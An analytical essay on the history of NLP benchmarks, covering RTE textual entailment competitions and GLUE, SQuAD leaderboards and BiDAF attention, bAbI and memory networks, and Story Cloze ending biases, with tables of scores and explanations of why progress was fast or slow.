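It is only partly true that scores for textual entailment, the oldest of the tests, stayed low for years and then rose sharply, as all four explanations require. The best score in the RTE competitions rose by 17 points between 2005 and 2006 and reached 80% in 2007. In 2018, GPT scored 56% on a test made from the same competitions' questions.

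### The competitions of 2005 to 2009

PASCAL, a European research network, ran the first three competitions, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology joined as an organiser in 2008. The organisers balanced the pairs so that the hypothesis followed from the premise in about half of them, so random guessing would score 50% on average. The table gives results for the yes-or-no task, the only one that all five editions offered. The median is calculated from each team's best run.

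| Edition | Teams | Best | Median | Word-overlap baseline | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE-1, 2005 | 16 | 58.6% | 56.2% | 55.4% | About 80% |
| RTE-2, 2006 | 23 | 75.4% | 59.0% | 54.4% | 89.2% |
| RTE-3, 2007 | 26 | 80.0% | 61.8% | 62.4% | 87.8% |
| RTE-4, 2008 | 26 | 74.6% | 58.3% | 56.6% | Not reported |
| RTE-5, 2009 | 20 | 73.5% | 61.5% | 57.5% | Not reported |

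Most of these numbers come from the overview in Bentivogli and colleagues' account of the fifth competition. They give 70% as the best score of 2005, but that run answered only 19% of the pairs. The same team's run on all 800 pairs scored 49.5%. According to PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the best score among runs that answered every pair was 58.6%, which two teams reached. Random guessing would beat 54.6% about once in a hundred attempts, so the better entrants were slightly above chance.

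The 97.02% agreement that Nangia and Bowman list for the fifth edition is also wrong. It is a kappa value (agreement beyond chance) from a separate search task. For the yes-or-no pairs, Bentivogli and colleagues say only that they discarded about 25% because the three annotators did not all agree. When three people answer yes or no without all agreeing, one of the three possible pairings still agrees. Average agreement between two annotators was therefore about 0.75 + 0.25/3 = 83%, or slightly less, because these annotators had three labels to choose from. The same calculation for 2007, when the organisers discarded 19.2% of pairs, gives 87.2%, close to the reported 87.8%.

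Scores could exceed these agreement figures because the organisers removed the disputed pairs before the competition. Johan Bos and Katja Markert, who entered in 2005, judged that year's whole test set themselves and matched the official answers on 95% of it. People did far better than every program in all five years.

### Why the years are hard to compare

The organisers changed the pairs for each edition. In 2005 they collected pairs for seven applications, including machine translation and reading comprehension. For the second edition, Bar-Haim, Dagan and colleagues took most pairs from the output of real systems to make them more realistic (*The second pascal recognising textual entailment challenge*, 2006). The average premise grew from 26 words in the first test set to 40 in the fourth and 99 in the fifth. The organisers also stopped correcting errors in the texts in the fifth edition.

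The mix of applications also affected scores. In 2007, average accuracy was 71% on pairs from question answering but 52% on pairs from information extraction, in which a program has to confirm a relation such as who owns what. The 2008 test set had a larger share of information extraction pairs and a smaller share of question answering pairs.

Word overlap probably mattered most. In the 2005 test set, premises contained on average 69% of the hypothesis's words when the hypothesis followed and 64% when it did not. In 2007 the figures were 70% and 56%, so a program that only counted shared words scored 62.4%, beating more than half of that year's teams. In 2008 the organisers began deliberately including contradictions, which share many words with their premises. In one, the premise says that British Airways, "already Europe's third-largest airline", is in merger talks with Iberia, and the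 hypothesis is that Iberia is Europe's third-largest airline. By 2009 contradictions overlapped with their premises slightly more than true entailments did.

Subtracting the word-overlap baseline from the best score removes some of the difference in difficulty between years. The winner's margin over the baseline was 3 points in 2005, then 21, 18, 18 and 16. By this measure, the best systems improved in only one year. The median team never beat the baseline by as much as 5 points.

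The entrants also changed. Language Computer Corporation, a Texas company, had the best score from 2006 to 2008 but did not enter the main task in 2009. A team from the University of Iași scored 69.1% in 2007, 72.1% in 2008 and 73.5% in 2009, when it won. Its scores rose while the questions became harder, so the falling top score does not mean the field was getting worse. In *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues (2008) considered a real comparison between years impossible because the datasets differed.

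### Why Hickl's systems led

Andrew Hickl's team at Language Computer Corporation won in 2006 with GROUNDHOG and in 2007 with a system Hickl built with Jeremy Bensley. The 2007 system scored 80%, 8 points more than the runner-up. Most teams scored between 59% and 66%.

One reason was the breadth of Hickl and Bensley's system. The organisers' report, *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007), lists nine kinds of component, such as word similarity, logical inference and working out what pronouns refer to. Hickl and Bensley used six of them, more than anyone else. Besides their method of listing a writer's commitments, they could draw on their company's existing software for extracting relations from text.

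Hickl and Bensley also added a large corpus of entailment examples to the 800 pairs in the official development set. Such examples can be collected without manual labelling. For instance, a newspaper headline usually follows from the first sentence of its article, so a news archive provides many positive pairs. Giampiccolo and colleagues cite this corpus as evidence that large resources were still crucial to performance, though they do not separate its effect from that of the other components.

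### A different task in 2010 and 2011

The organisers dropped the isolated pairs after 2009. *The Sixth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues) describes the new task, in which a program received a hypothesis and up to 100 sentences that a search engine had found for it in ten news articles. The program had to pick every sentence that entailed the hypothesis. It could use the rest of the articles, and often had to. For the hypothesis that Lance Armstrong is a Tour de France winner, one correct sentence refers to "the Texan" and his first "Tour win", and the rest of the article shows that these mean Armstrong and the Tour de France.

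In the 2010 test set, only 945 of the 19,972 candidate sentences entailed the hypothesis they were paired with. A program that always answered no would have been right 95% of the time, so the organisers scored entries by F1 instead of accuracy.

| | Teams | Best F1 | Median F1 | Search-engine baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial task, 2009 | 8 | 45.6 | 30.2 | 47.2 |
| RTE-6, 2010 | 18 | 48.0 | 36.1 | 34.6 |
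| RTE-7, 2011 | 13 | 48.0 | 41.9 | 37.4 |

The baseline accepts the search engine's top few results as correct. It beat every team in the 2009 trial, but teams in that trial searched all the sentences in the articles, so the scores are not strictly comparable with later ones. Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues kept the task the same in 2011 (*The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*), so this comparison is the closest the series comes to a repeated measurement. The best score did not change. The median rose by almost 6 points, but the baseline also rose by nearly 3.

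The yes-or-no competition never returned, so no official series of scores covers the years between 2009 and GLUE's release in 2018.

### The GLUE version

GLUE merges the pairs from the first, second, third and fifth competitions. The original test sets of those four contain 800 + 800 + 800 + 600 = 3,000 pairs, and GLUE's RTE test set also has about 3,000, so GLUE probably reuses them as they were. If so, the old results allow an estimate of what the competition winners would have scored on it:

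(0.586 × 800 + 0.754 × 800 + 0.800 × 800 + 0.735 × 600) / 3,000 = 71.8%

The same calculation gives 57.4% for the word-overlap baseline. The table compares these two estimates with the scores of neural networks.

| System | Date | GLUE version of RTE |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 2018 | 51.9% |
| LSTM with ELMo | 2018 | 52.3% |
| GPT | June 2018 | 56.0% |
| Word overlap (estimate) | | 57% |
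| BERT, larger version | October 2018 | 70.1% |
| Competition winners (estimate) | 2005–2009 | 72% |
| BERT, trained on MultiNLI first | Late 2018 | 80.1% |
| MT-DNN | May 2019 | 85.1% |
| People | 2019 | 93.6% |

GPT did no better than counting shared words, and BERT only matched the feature-based competition winners of a decade earlier. Scores rose quickly until 2007 and then levelled off. They fell to near chance when researchers switched to neural networks, and passed their earlier level at the end of 2018. MT-DNN scored 29 points higher than GPT had eleven months before, but only about 13 points higher than the competition winners had ten years before.

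The 72% is a rough estimate. It is too high as a forecast for any one system because it combines different systems and uses the best of many entries each year. On the other hand, the 2005 winners were first attempts, and Hickl's 2007 system would probably have scored higher than 58.6% on the 2005 questions. GLUE's networks also had the advantage of training on about 2,500 pairs, while the official sets had 567 to 800 each. Hickl's 80.0% cannot be compared directly with BERT's 70.1%, because Hickl's score comes only from the year in which word overlap helped most.

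### What MT-DNN owed to MultiNLI

MT-DNN (multi-task deep neural network) is a version of BERT from Microsoft. Nangia and Bowman call it BigBird. Its developers fine-tuned a single network on several GLUE tasks together, so each update from one task also changed the network used for the others. Because MultiNLI has far more training pairs than RTE, the network learned about entailment mostly from MultiNLI.

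MT-DNN scored 15 points higher than BERT on RTE but only 1.2 points higher on MultiNLI's familiar genres (87.9% against 86.7%) and 1.5 points higher on its new genres. If MT-DNN had been much better at entailment in general, it should have beaten BERT by more on MultiNLI. BERT had been trained on all of MultiNLI's training labels before it was tested on MultiNLI, but on none of them before it was tested on RTE.

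Phang and colleagues raised BERT's RTE score by 10 points, two thirds of MT-DNN's gain, by training it on MultiNLI before RTE. The other 5 points of MT-DNN's gain may come from the remaining GLUE tasks or from differences in the training procedure, but these results don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Later models

RoBERTa scored higher than MT-DNN on RTE later in 2019, and within a few years the best fine-tuned models roughly matched the estimated human score. Current models are far stronger, but their developers rarely report RTE because its scores no longer distinguish strong systems from one another.

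The human estimate of 93.6% comes from only 500 questions, so its standard error is 1.1 points, and a model at 92% could be as good as the crowdworkers or slightly worse. On questions where all five crowdworkers gave the same answer, they agreed with the official one 97.4% of the time. Some of the remaining 2.6% are presumably errors in the test, which a model would have to reproduce to get a perfect score. The competition pairs have also been online for well over a decade, so a current model's pretraining data may include them and their answers.

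### Which explanations the scores support

In an entry to the 2005 workshop, Lucy Vanderwende and colleagues at Microsoft Research judged which test pairs an ideal program could settle using only grammar, or grammar and a thesaurus. PASCAL gives their results as 37% for grammar alone and 49% with the thesaurus added. A program that got those 49% right and guessed on the rest would score 74.5%, 16 points more than the best entrants, so the programs of 2005 could have improved a lot without any facts about the world. The other half of the pairs required more than grammar and a thesaurus. Missing knowledge could explain why the winners levelled off between 73% and 80%, if later test sets resembled the first in this respect. However, removing WordNet and similar resources from systems in 2009 had only a small effect, which is evidence against this explanation.

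The evidence here better supports a shortage of labeled examples than a lack of knowledge as the explanation for slow progress. Extra examples helped the best feature-based team in 2007, and in 2018 they produced most of the rise from BERT to MT-DNN. More examples were not enough on their own, since they helped LSTMs much less.

BERT scored 14 points higher than GPT with the same 2,500 RTE pairs, so better pretraining clearly helped. GPT's pretraining had also taught it something useful for entailment, but RTE had too few examples for GPT to learn to use it. With those examples alone, GPT did no better than word overlap. Training on MultiNLI raised its score by 13 points, about twice the gain of an LSTM with attention.

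Faults in the test explain the high scores better than the low ones. Word overlap predicted the answers unusually well in 2007, the year of the record, and researchers later built the entailment tests HANS and ANLI to test how much newer models relied on such shortcuts. Ambiguous questions would lower scores, but they were not BERT's main problem. On the questions where all five crowdworkers agreed, BERT scored 73.0%, only 3 points above its overall result and 24 points below humans.

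## SQuAD and bAbI, which moved before pretrained transformers

Models made major progress on SQuAD and bAbI before BERT. A network had solved all twenty bAbI tasks by the end of 2016, and another system passed the human score on SQuAD in September 2018, a few days before BERT's first entry.

### The SQuAD leaderboard

Stanford University keeps a public leaderboard for SQuAD. Teams submit their programs, and Stanford runs them on unreleased test questions. Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017), in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*, counted more than 17 teams by April 2017. In the table, an ensemble is a system that combines the answers of several trained networks.

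| Date | System | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Logistic regression | 40.4 | 51.0 |
| August 2016 | Match-LSTM | 60.5 | 70.7 |
| November 2016 | BiDAF | 68.0 | 77.3 |
| October 2017 | R-NET | 76.5 | 84.3 |
| November 2017 | Improved BiDAF with ELMo | 78.6 | 85.8 |
| 3 January 2018 | r-net+ (ensemble) | 82.7 | 88.5 |
| July 2018 | QANet (ensemble) | 84.5 | 90.5 |
| 26 September 2018 | nlnet (ensemble) | 86.0 | 91.7 |
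| 5 October 2018 | BERT (ensemble) | 87.4 | 93.2 |
| July 2021 | ANNA | 90.6 | 95.7 |
| | People | 82.3 | 91.2 |

Microsoft's r-net+ was the first entry to pass the human exact-match score, and Alibaba's SLQA+ followed two days later. r-net+ exceeded the human score by 0.35 points, or about 33 of the 9,533 test questions, which is less than one standard error. No entry passed the human F1 score for almost nine more months.

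The human F1 was 91.2, which is 40.2 points above the first system's 51.0. Match-LSTM had closed 49% of that gap by August 2016. The best entry of October 2017, just before ELMo appeared on the leaderboard, had closed 88% with an F1 of 86.5. Microsoft's nlnet closed the rest nine days before BERT's entry, so by this measure BERT closed none of the gap, though it raised the best F1 by 1.5 points. Among single networks, the best F1 before BERT was 90.1, which closed 97% of the gap, and BERT's was 91.8.

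It is uncertain how much pretraining helped nlnet. *BERT* notes that the top systems on the leaderboard had no up-to-date public descriptions, so nlnet may have used a pretrained language model such as ELMo. BERT's entry was also trained on questions from another dataset, TriviaQA, though leaving them out lowered its score by at most 0.4 points.

### Attention between question and passage

Rajpurkar and colleagues' logistic regression system scored candidate phrases using 180 million hand-designed features. It picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time, so most of the difficulty was finding the right words within it. Neural networks got better at this by comparing every word of the passage with every word of the question.

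Shuohang Wang and Jing Jiang first built such a network for textual entailment. It reads the hypothesis one word at a time, using attention at each word to take a weighted average of the premise. *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (2016) applies the same design to SQuAD, with the passage in place of the hypothesis and the question in place of the premise.

Three months later, *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) introduced BiDAF, which computes attention in both directions. In the earlier example, Thomas Hale moved his looms "from the city of Derby to the city of Leeds", and the question is "Where did Hale move his looms?"

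BiDAF starts by giving each word a vector, made from its GloVe vector and a second vector computed from its letters. LSTMs running in both directions then adjust each vector to its context. The result is a vector **h**ₜ for each passage word *t* and a vector **u**ⱼ for each question word *j*. For each pair of words, BiDAF computes a similarity:

Sₜⱼ = **w** · [**h**ₜ; **u**ⱼ; **h**ₜ∘**u**ⱼ]

The brackets join three vectors end to end, ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the network learns **w** in training. The sentence about Hale has 17 words and the question has 6, so there are 102 similarities.

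Attention from passage to question converts each passage word's similarities into weights that add up to 1:

aₜⱼ = exp(Sₜⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Sₜₖ)

Suppose "Leeds" has a similarity of 2 with "where" and 0 with the other five question words. The weight on "where" is then e² / (e² + 5) = 0.60, and each of the other words gets 0.08. BiDAF uses these weights to average the question vectors, so the average for "Leeds" is mostly "where". After training, the vector for "where" was similar to those for place names, and the vector for "when" was similar to those for years.

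In the other direction, BiDAF takes each passage word's highest similarity with any question word and converts these 17 numbers into weights. The weighted average of the passage vectors is a single vector, **h̃**, dominated by words that matter to the question, such as "Hale" and "looms".

Each passage word now has its own vector, its summary of the question, and the products of its vector with that summary and with **h̃**. Two more layers of LSTMs process this sequence. They are needed here because "Derby" matches "where" as well as "Leeds" does, and only "from" and "to" distinguish them. Finally, BiDAF gives every word a probability of starting the answer and a probability of ending it, then picks the span with the highest product of its first word's start probability and its last word's end probability.

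Seo and colleagues removed parts of BiDAF to see what each contributed. These are F1 scores on the development questions, from one run each:

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Complete BiDAF | 77.3 |
| Without letter-based vectors | 75.4 |
| Without attention from question to passage | 73.7 |
| Without attention from passage to question | 67.7 |
| Without GloVe vectors | 66.8 |

Replacing each passage word's own summary of the question with one average for all words lowered the score by 9.6 points. Removing the GloVe vectors lowered it slightly more, so even with almost 90,000 labelled questions, this network of 2.6 million parameters depended heavily on word vectors trained on raw text.

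Later systems extended the use of attention. *R-NET* also matched the passage against itself, so that a word could draw on evidence elsewhere in it. In *QANet*, Yu, Dohan and colleagues (2018) replaced the LSTMs with self-attention and convolutions, which combine neighbouring words. Their network trained 3 to 13 times faster than recurrent ones. They used the time saved to train on extra examples produced by machine translation, and a single network reached an F1 of 84.6. Self-attention, the transformer's central mechanism, was therefore already working on SQuAD without BERT's kind of pretraining.

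Pretraining without attention did less well. *TRANS-BLSTM* (2020) replaces the transformer in the smaller BERT with a two-way LSTM with the same number of layers. F1 on the development questions fell from 90.1 to 83.4, below the 85.6 of the 2017 system that combined BiDAF's attention with ELMo. An LSTM with different dimensions or training settings might have done better, so the comparison is rough.

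### What the human score measured

To estimate human performance, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers to every development and test question. They treated the second answer as the human's prediction and scored it against the others. On the first version of the test questions, this gave 77.0 for exact match and 86.8 for F1. The leaderboard uses a revised version, SQuAD 1.1, and lists human scores of 82.3 and 91.2.

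Most mismatches were about where an answer should begin and end. One annotator might mark "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". Annotators had to pick the shortest adequate answer, at a recommended pace of five questions every two minutes. The human score therefore depends as much on how consistently people in a hurry mark boundaries as on how well they understand the passage. A network can learn the most common convention from the training answers.

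The procedure also favours machines slightly. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, and each of three annotators picks one at random. The second annotator agrees with at least one of the other two with probability 1 − (½)² = 75%. A system that picks the same way has three answers to match, so it would succeed with probability 1 − (½)³ = 87.5% and beat the human score on such questions despite reading no better.

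Using a different method, *NewsQA* (2016) reports a human F1 of 80.7 on SQuAD. By that measure, BiDAF's ensemble matched human performance in December 2016, with an F1 of 81.1. In *Know What You Don’t Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) thought SQuAD's original human score was probably too low, because it measured one person's answers instead of a majority vote.

Whichever figure is right, it applies only to questions like SQuAD's. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built new test sets in the same format. On new questions about Wikipedia articles, they found no sign that years of submissions had overfitted the hidden test set. But the systems' average F1 fell by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while a strong human baseline fell little or not at all.

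SQuAD 1.1 also makes the task easier by guaranteeing that the passage contains the answer. If a question asks for a year and the passage mentions only one, a system can answer without checking what happened in that year.

### SQuAD 2.0

SQuAD 2.0 removed the guarantee that the passage contains the answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that the passage could not answer, each with something in the passage that looked like an answer. They mixed these with the old questions, and a system has to abstain when there is no answer. For example, one passage mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty that banned hunting certain whales. A crowdworker asked for the name of the treaty, which the passage does not give, and the act is the plausible wrong answer.

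The best system tested, an improved BiDAF with ELMo, had an F1 of 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1 and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0. Of the 8,862 test questions in SQuAD 2.0, 4,332 have no answer, so a program that always abstains scores 48.9. The human F1 on SQuAD 2.0, this time from a majority vote of about five people per question, was 89.5. The system was therefore 23 points behind people, compared with 5 points on SQuAD 1.1.

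| Date | System | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Improved BiDAF with ELMo | 66.3 |
| 13 September 2018 | nlnet | 77.1 |
| 5 November 2018 | F-Net | 78.0 |
| 8 November 2018 | BERT | 83.1 |
| January 2019 | BERT-based ensemble, Microsoft | 87.6 |
| 20 March 2019 | BERT-based ensemble, Harbin Institute of Technology and iFLYTEK | 89.5 |
| June 2021 | IE-Net (ensemble) | 93.2 |

BERT needed little adaptation to handle unanswerable questions. It scores "no answer" as a stretch of text at a special symbol before the question, and gives an answer only if the best stretch of the passage beats that score by a margin chosen using the development questions.

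F-Net had closed half of the 23.2-point gap between the first system and people (11.7 points) in about five months. Systems built on BERT closed the other half in another four and a half months. The March 2019 entry was the first to pass both human scores, by 0.3 points on exact match and 0.02 on F1.

Progress then slowed. As of May 2024, the best entries on both versions dated from 2021. In Metaculus' *What will the highest Exact Match rate of the best-performing model* (2020), the median prediction from 26 forecasters was that the best exact match score on SQuAD 2.0 would be 91.9 at the end of 2022. It was 90.9, unchanged since June 2021. Errors in the test left little room for improvement. In a sample of 100 questions labeled unanswerable, 7 had an answer, which suggests that the official answer is wrong for about 3% of the test. The lack of higher scores after 2021 therefore indicates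 little about how well current models read.

### The twenty bAbI tasks

SQuAD's questions came from people, whereas a program generates every sentence in bAbI. The tasks cover these skills:

| Tasks | What the questions require |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Combining one, two or three facts |
| 4–5 | Working out who did what to whom, or what is where relative to what |
| 6–10 | Yes-or-no answers, counting, lists, negation and uncertainty |
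| 11–13 | Pronouns, and sentences about two people at once |
| 14 | The order of events |
| 15–16 | Deduction and induction from simple rules |
| 17–19 | Positions, sizes and routes |
| 20 | Motives, such as why someone went to the kitchen |

According to *What's my model inside of?* (2024), a question in bAbI's task 1 follows 6 sentences on average, one of which is relevant. In task 3, three of about 52 sentences are relevant. The standard training set has 1,000 questions per task, but most researchers soon moved to a version with 10,000.

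Weston and his colleagues at Facebook had already designed a network suited to such questions, the memory network. Suppose the story is:

1. John picked up the football.
2. Mary went to the office.
3. John went to the playground.
4. Sandra moved to the kitchen.

The question is where the football is. No sentence contains both "football" and "playground", so the network has to look twice:

- It stores each sentence as a vector, along with its place in the story.
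- It scores every stored sentence against the question. Sentence 1 wins because it mentions the football.
- It scores the sentences again, now against the question and sentence 1 together. John has become relevant, so sentence 3 wins. If John had moved several times, the network would have to prefer the latest move.
- It scores every word in the vocabulary against the question and both chosen sentences, and answers "playground".

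The first version learned these steps from labels that Weston and colleagues supplied with the tasks, marking the relevant sentences. A 2015 version replaced each choice of a single sentence with a weighted average over all the sentences, so it could learn from the answers alone. This is essentially repeated attention between question and passage. Seo and colleagues suggested that BiDAF could repeat its attention in the same way.

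### How the Recurrent Entity Network solved them

A memory network searches the story only after it knows the question. The Recurrent Entity Network, which a team including Weston and Bordes introduced in December 2016, instead keeps a running record of the situation as it reads. It has a fixed number of memory slots. Each slot *j* has a key **w**ⱼ, which can come to stand for something like the football, and a content vector **h**ⱼ. When the network reads a sentence with vector **s**, it computes a gate for each slot:

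gⱼ = σ(**s** · **h**ⱼ + **s** · **w**ⱼ)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the gate is close to 1, the network adds new information to the slot, and if it is close to 0, the slot barely changes.

The sentence about John picking up the football matches the football's key, so its slot opens and records John. The next sentence about John does not mention the football, but it matches the slot's content, which now includes him. The slot opens again and records the playground. By the time the question comes, the two facts are already combined, and the network only has to find the right slot and read out the place. (This is an idealised account, since a trained network need not assign one slot to each object.)

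*Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (2016) describes its model as the first to solve all the bAbI tasks. The model learned its word vectors from the tasks themselves, without pretraining on other text. However, it needed 10,000 training examples per task. With 1,000, performance dropped considerably, and the paper calls the 1,000-example version an open problem.

### Why the bAbI result did not transfer

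A simulation with four characters, six places and five ways of saying that someone moved can produce only 4 × 6 × 5 = 120 different sentences about movement. With 10,000 questions, each following six sentences, a network processes each of the 120 about 500 times in one pass through the data. It never encounters an unfamiliar name, an ambiguous word or a new way to say that somebody left a room. After this training, it has no vectors for most English words, so it cannot process a news article.

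The design could still be useful on ordinary text if researchers retrained it. The paper reports competitive results on one real-world dataset, though they fall far short of the complete success on bAbI. Besides tracking where things are, a network has to recognise the many ways text can describe a change.

Researchers still build on the bAbI tasks. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) uses an expanded version in which questions get harder as the number of preceding statements grows. It repeats the concern that bAbI's small set of words and entities may limit generalization. BABILong, from 2024, hides bAbI's facts in long stretches of books, and its developers found that popular language models effectively used only 10% to 20% of the text they could take in. The results show that a simple two-fact question can become hard again when the facts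 are difficult to find, but they are a poor guide to how models perform in 2026.

### Many labels and self-contained questions

The two bAbI settings are better evidence that a shortage of labels limited performance than a comparison of different datasets is, because performance fell with fewer examples even though the tasks and the network stayed the same. The regularity of bAbI's language probably explains why as few as 10,000 examples were enough.

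If missing knowledge was the main obstacle on other benchmarks, we would also expect rapid progress on SQuAD, because its passages supply most of what a reader needs. Rajpurkar and colleagues judged that 9.1% of sampled SQuAD questions required world knowledge to match the question's wording to the passage. Seo and colleagues examined 50 of BiDAF's errors and attributed only 4% to missing outside knowledge and half to slightly wrong answer boundaries. Because SQuAD has many labels and also requires little outside knowledge, progress on it can't show which of the two mattered more.

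A large labeled training set did not guarantee success on SQuAD 2.0. It has 130,319 training questions, a third of them unanswerable, yet the first systems scored 23 points below people. They had done well on SQuAD 1.1 partly because of a fault in that test, which guaranteed that every question had an answer in the passage. On SQuAD 2.0, which removed that guarantee, BERT and its variants accounted for half of the progress to the human score, compared with almost none on SQuAD 1.1.

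## Story Cloze and LAMBADA

Story Cloze and LAMBADA are closer to ordinary language modelling than the other tests. A language model can choose between two Story Cloze endings by comparing their probabilities given the story, and it can fill in LAMBADA's missing word by predicting the next word. Neither task needs labelled examples or a new output layer, so better language models should raise both scores directly. They eventually did, but the first large gains came after researchers found that many Story Cloze answers could be guessed from the endings alone, and began to let LAMBADA systems pick a word from the passage.

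### Writing the stories and endings

Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues introduced Story Cloze in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016). They paid 932 crowdworkers to write 49,255 five-sentence stories about everyday life. Each story had to be realistic, with a clear beginning and end and nothing irrelevant in between.

They then showed the first four sentences of 13,500 stories to other workers, who wrote a right and a wrong ending for each. Both endings had to mention a character from the story and make sense on their own. In one story, Tom takes Sheryl to a carnival and gets down on one knee at the Ferris wheel. In the right ending he asks her to marry him, and in the wrong one he wipes mud off his boot. Three more people rated each completed story. Mostafazadeh and colleagues kept a question only if all three found the story coherent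 with the right ending and none did with the wrong one. This left 3,742 questions, or 28%, which they split equally into a validation set and a test set.

The same worker wrote both endings to a story, so a system could not find the right ending by telling writers apart. Two simple methods did about as well as guessing: always choosing the first ending scored 51.3%, and choosing the ending that shared more words with the story scored 49.4%. The best of nine baselines, a network that turns the story and each ending into vectors and picks the closer ending, scored 58.5%. Mostafazadeh and colleagues concluded that a system would need some deeper understanding of stories to do well on the test. For about a year, no published system passed 60%.

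### Style in the endings

*LSDSem 2017 Shared Task* (Mostafazadeh, Roth and colleagues, 2017) reports eight entries in a Story Cloze competition held at a workshop that year. One team, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), showed in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* that a system could do well without reading the stories. They trained a simple classifier on the endings alone, using the length of the ending, short sequences of characters, and short sequences of words in which parts of speech replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

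Given one ending at a time, the classifier judged correctly whether it was right or wrong 64.5% of the time. Given both endings of a test question, it picked the right one 72.4% of the time. Most of this difference would be expected just from seeing both endings. If the classifier's scores for right and wrong endings follow bell curves of equal width, 64.5% accuracy means the centers of the curves are 0.74 standard deviations apart, which would give 70% accuracy on pairs.

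People evidently write differently when they have to write a wrong ending. Wrong endings more often began with a name, ended with a noun and used negative words such as "hates". Right endings had more pronouns and used "and" more often. A later analysis found that "pizza" was common in wrong endings, perhaps because workers replaced an object in the right ending with the first thing that came to mind.

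Schwartz and colleagues also trained an LSTM language model on the stories. When they chose the ending with the higher probability after the story, it scored only 55%. Some endings are improbable after any story, because they are long or contain rare words. To correct for this, Schwartz and colleagues divided by the probability of the ending on its own:

score = p(ending | story) / p(ending)

Suppose the model gives Tom's proposal a probability of 10⁻¹² after the story and 10⁻¹⁵ on its own, and gives the muddy boot 10⁻¹¹ in both cases. The boot is the more probable ending after the story, but the proposal has the higher ratio because the story made it a thousand times more probable and didn't change the boot's probability. Using the ratio raised the score to 67.7% with the same language model, and adding the style classifier raised it to 75.2%, the best result at the time.

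Chaturvedi, Peng and Roth (2017), in *Story Comprehension for Predicting What Happens Next*, took the opposite approach and designed features to represent the content of a story. In one of their examples, Wesley is jealous of his little sister and bites his aunt's hand. The right ending is that he was scolded, and the wrong one is that his aunt gave him a cookie for being so nice. Their system compares the endings in three ways:

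- A language model over types of event, trained on the stories and 20 years of the *New York Times*, estimates which event is more likely to follow the earlier ones.
- Counts of positive and negative words show how the mood of the story develops and which ending fits it.
- Word vectors measure how close the nouns and verbs of each ending are to those of the story.

A simple classifier with all these features scored 74.4%. The full system also estimated which of the three comparisons mattered most for each story and scored 77.6%.

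### Version 1.5

In *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018) tried to remove the cues in the endings. (Rishi Sharma is not the Sharma who wrote the Winograd program described earlier.) They collected 5,000 new stories and tested two ways of getting endings. In one, workers wrote both endings and tried to match their length and tone. In the other, the story's own last sentence was the right ending, and a second worker made the wrong ending by altering that sentence until the story no longer made sense. The worker could change the length by at most three words and could not simply insert "not". The second method left slightly fewer cues. After another round of human checks, it produced 1,571 validation and 1,571 test questions, known as version 1.5.

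| System | Version 1.0 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only the endings | 71.5% | 64.4% |
| Event, mood and topic features | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| Ending with the closest average word vector | 53.9% | 59.4% |
| People | 100% | 100% |

Chaturvedi and colleagues' system lost almost 17 points and fell below a classifier that was not given the story. Sharma and colleagues think the system had learned biases in the old endings, which its features for events and mood could capture indirectly. Retraining it on the new endings might have recovered some of the loss, but they do not say whether they did this.

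The revision only partly succeeded. Accuracy from the endings alone was still 64.4%, far above chance. Simple word similarity also predicted the right ending better than before, possibly because the same person now wrote the story and its right ending, while someone else altered the wrong one.

### Pretrained models on Story Cloze

In June 2018, Radford and colleagues reported 86.5% for GPT on version 1.0, 9 points above the previous best. GPT could have made this gain by finding subtler cues in the endings. *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (2019) tested this possibility for BERT by hiding the story:

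| System | Whole story | Ending only | Added by the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without BERT, version 1.0 | 77.8% | 75.9% | 1.9 |
| With BERT, version 1.0 | 90.1% | 80.6% | 9.5 |
| With BERT, version 1.5 | 82.0% | 69.1% | 12.9 |

BERT raised the score on Story Cloze version 1.0 by 12.3 points when given the story and by 4.7 points when given only the endings. It found more cues in the endings, but more than half of its gain depended on the story. It relied mostly on the story's last sentence. Removing that sentence lowered scores sharply, while removing the second or third sometimes raised them on version 1.5.

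GPT-3's results are harder to explain by cues in the endings. OpenAI reported about 83% on version 1.0 without labelled examples and 88% with some in the prompt. Without examples, GPT-3 had no labels from which to learn how the workers wrote wrong endings. Its answer was the ending to which it gave the higher probability, adjusted for length. Schwartz and colleagues' LSTM had scored 55% by nearly the same method, so most of the 28-point difference comes from a better language model.

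Story Cloze is now mainly useful for comparing smaller systems. *EventGround* (2024) still used both versions of the benchmark and trained on all but 100 of the validation questions.

Faults in the Story Cloze test made progress before 2018 look faster than it was. On version 1.0, systems before GPT had closed 55% of the gap between chance and the human score. On version 1.5, the ending-only classifier closed 29% of the gap, and BERT later closed 64%. GPT-3 did well without any labels, so a shortage of them was not decisive. The choice of training data did matter, because systems trained on complete stories learned from endings unlike those they had to judge. The endings of the complete stories averaged 11 words, compared with fewer than 9 for the right endings in the test, and a simple classifier could tell the two kinds apart 68.5% of the time.

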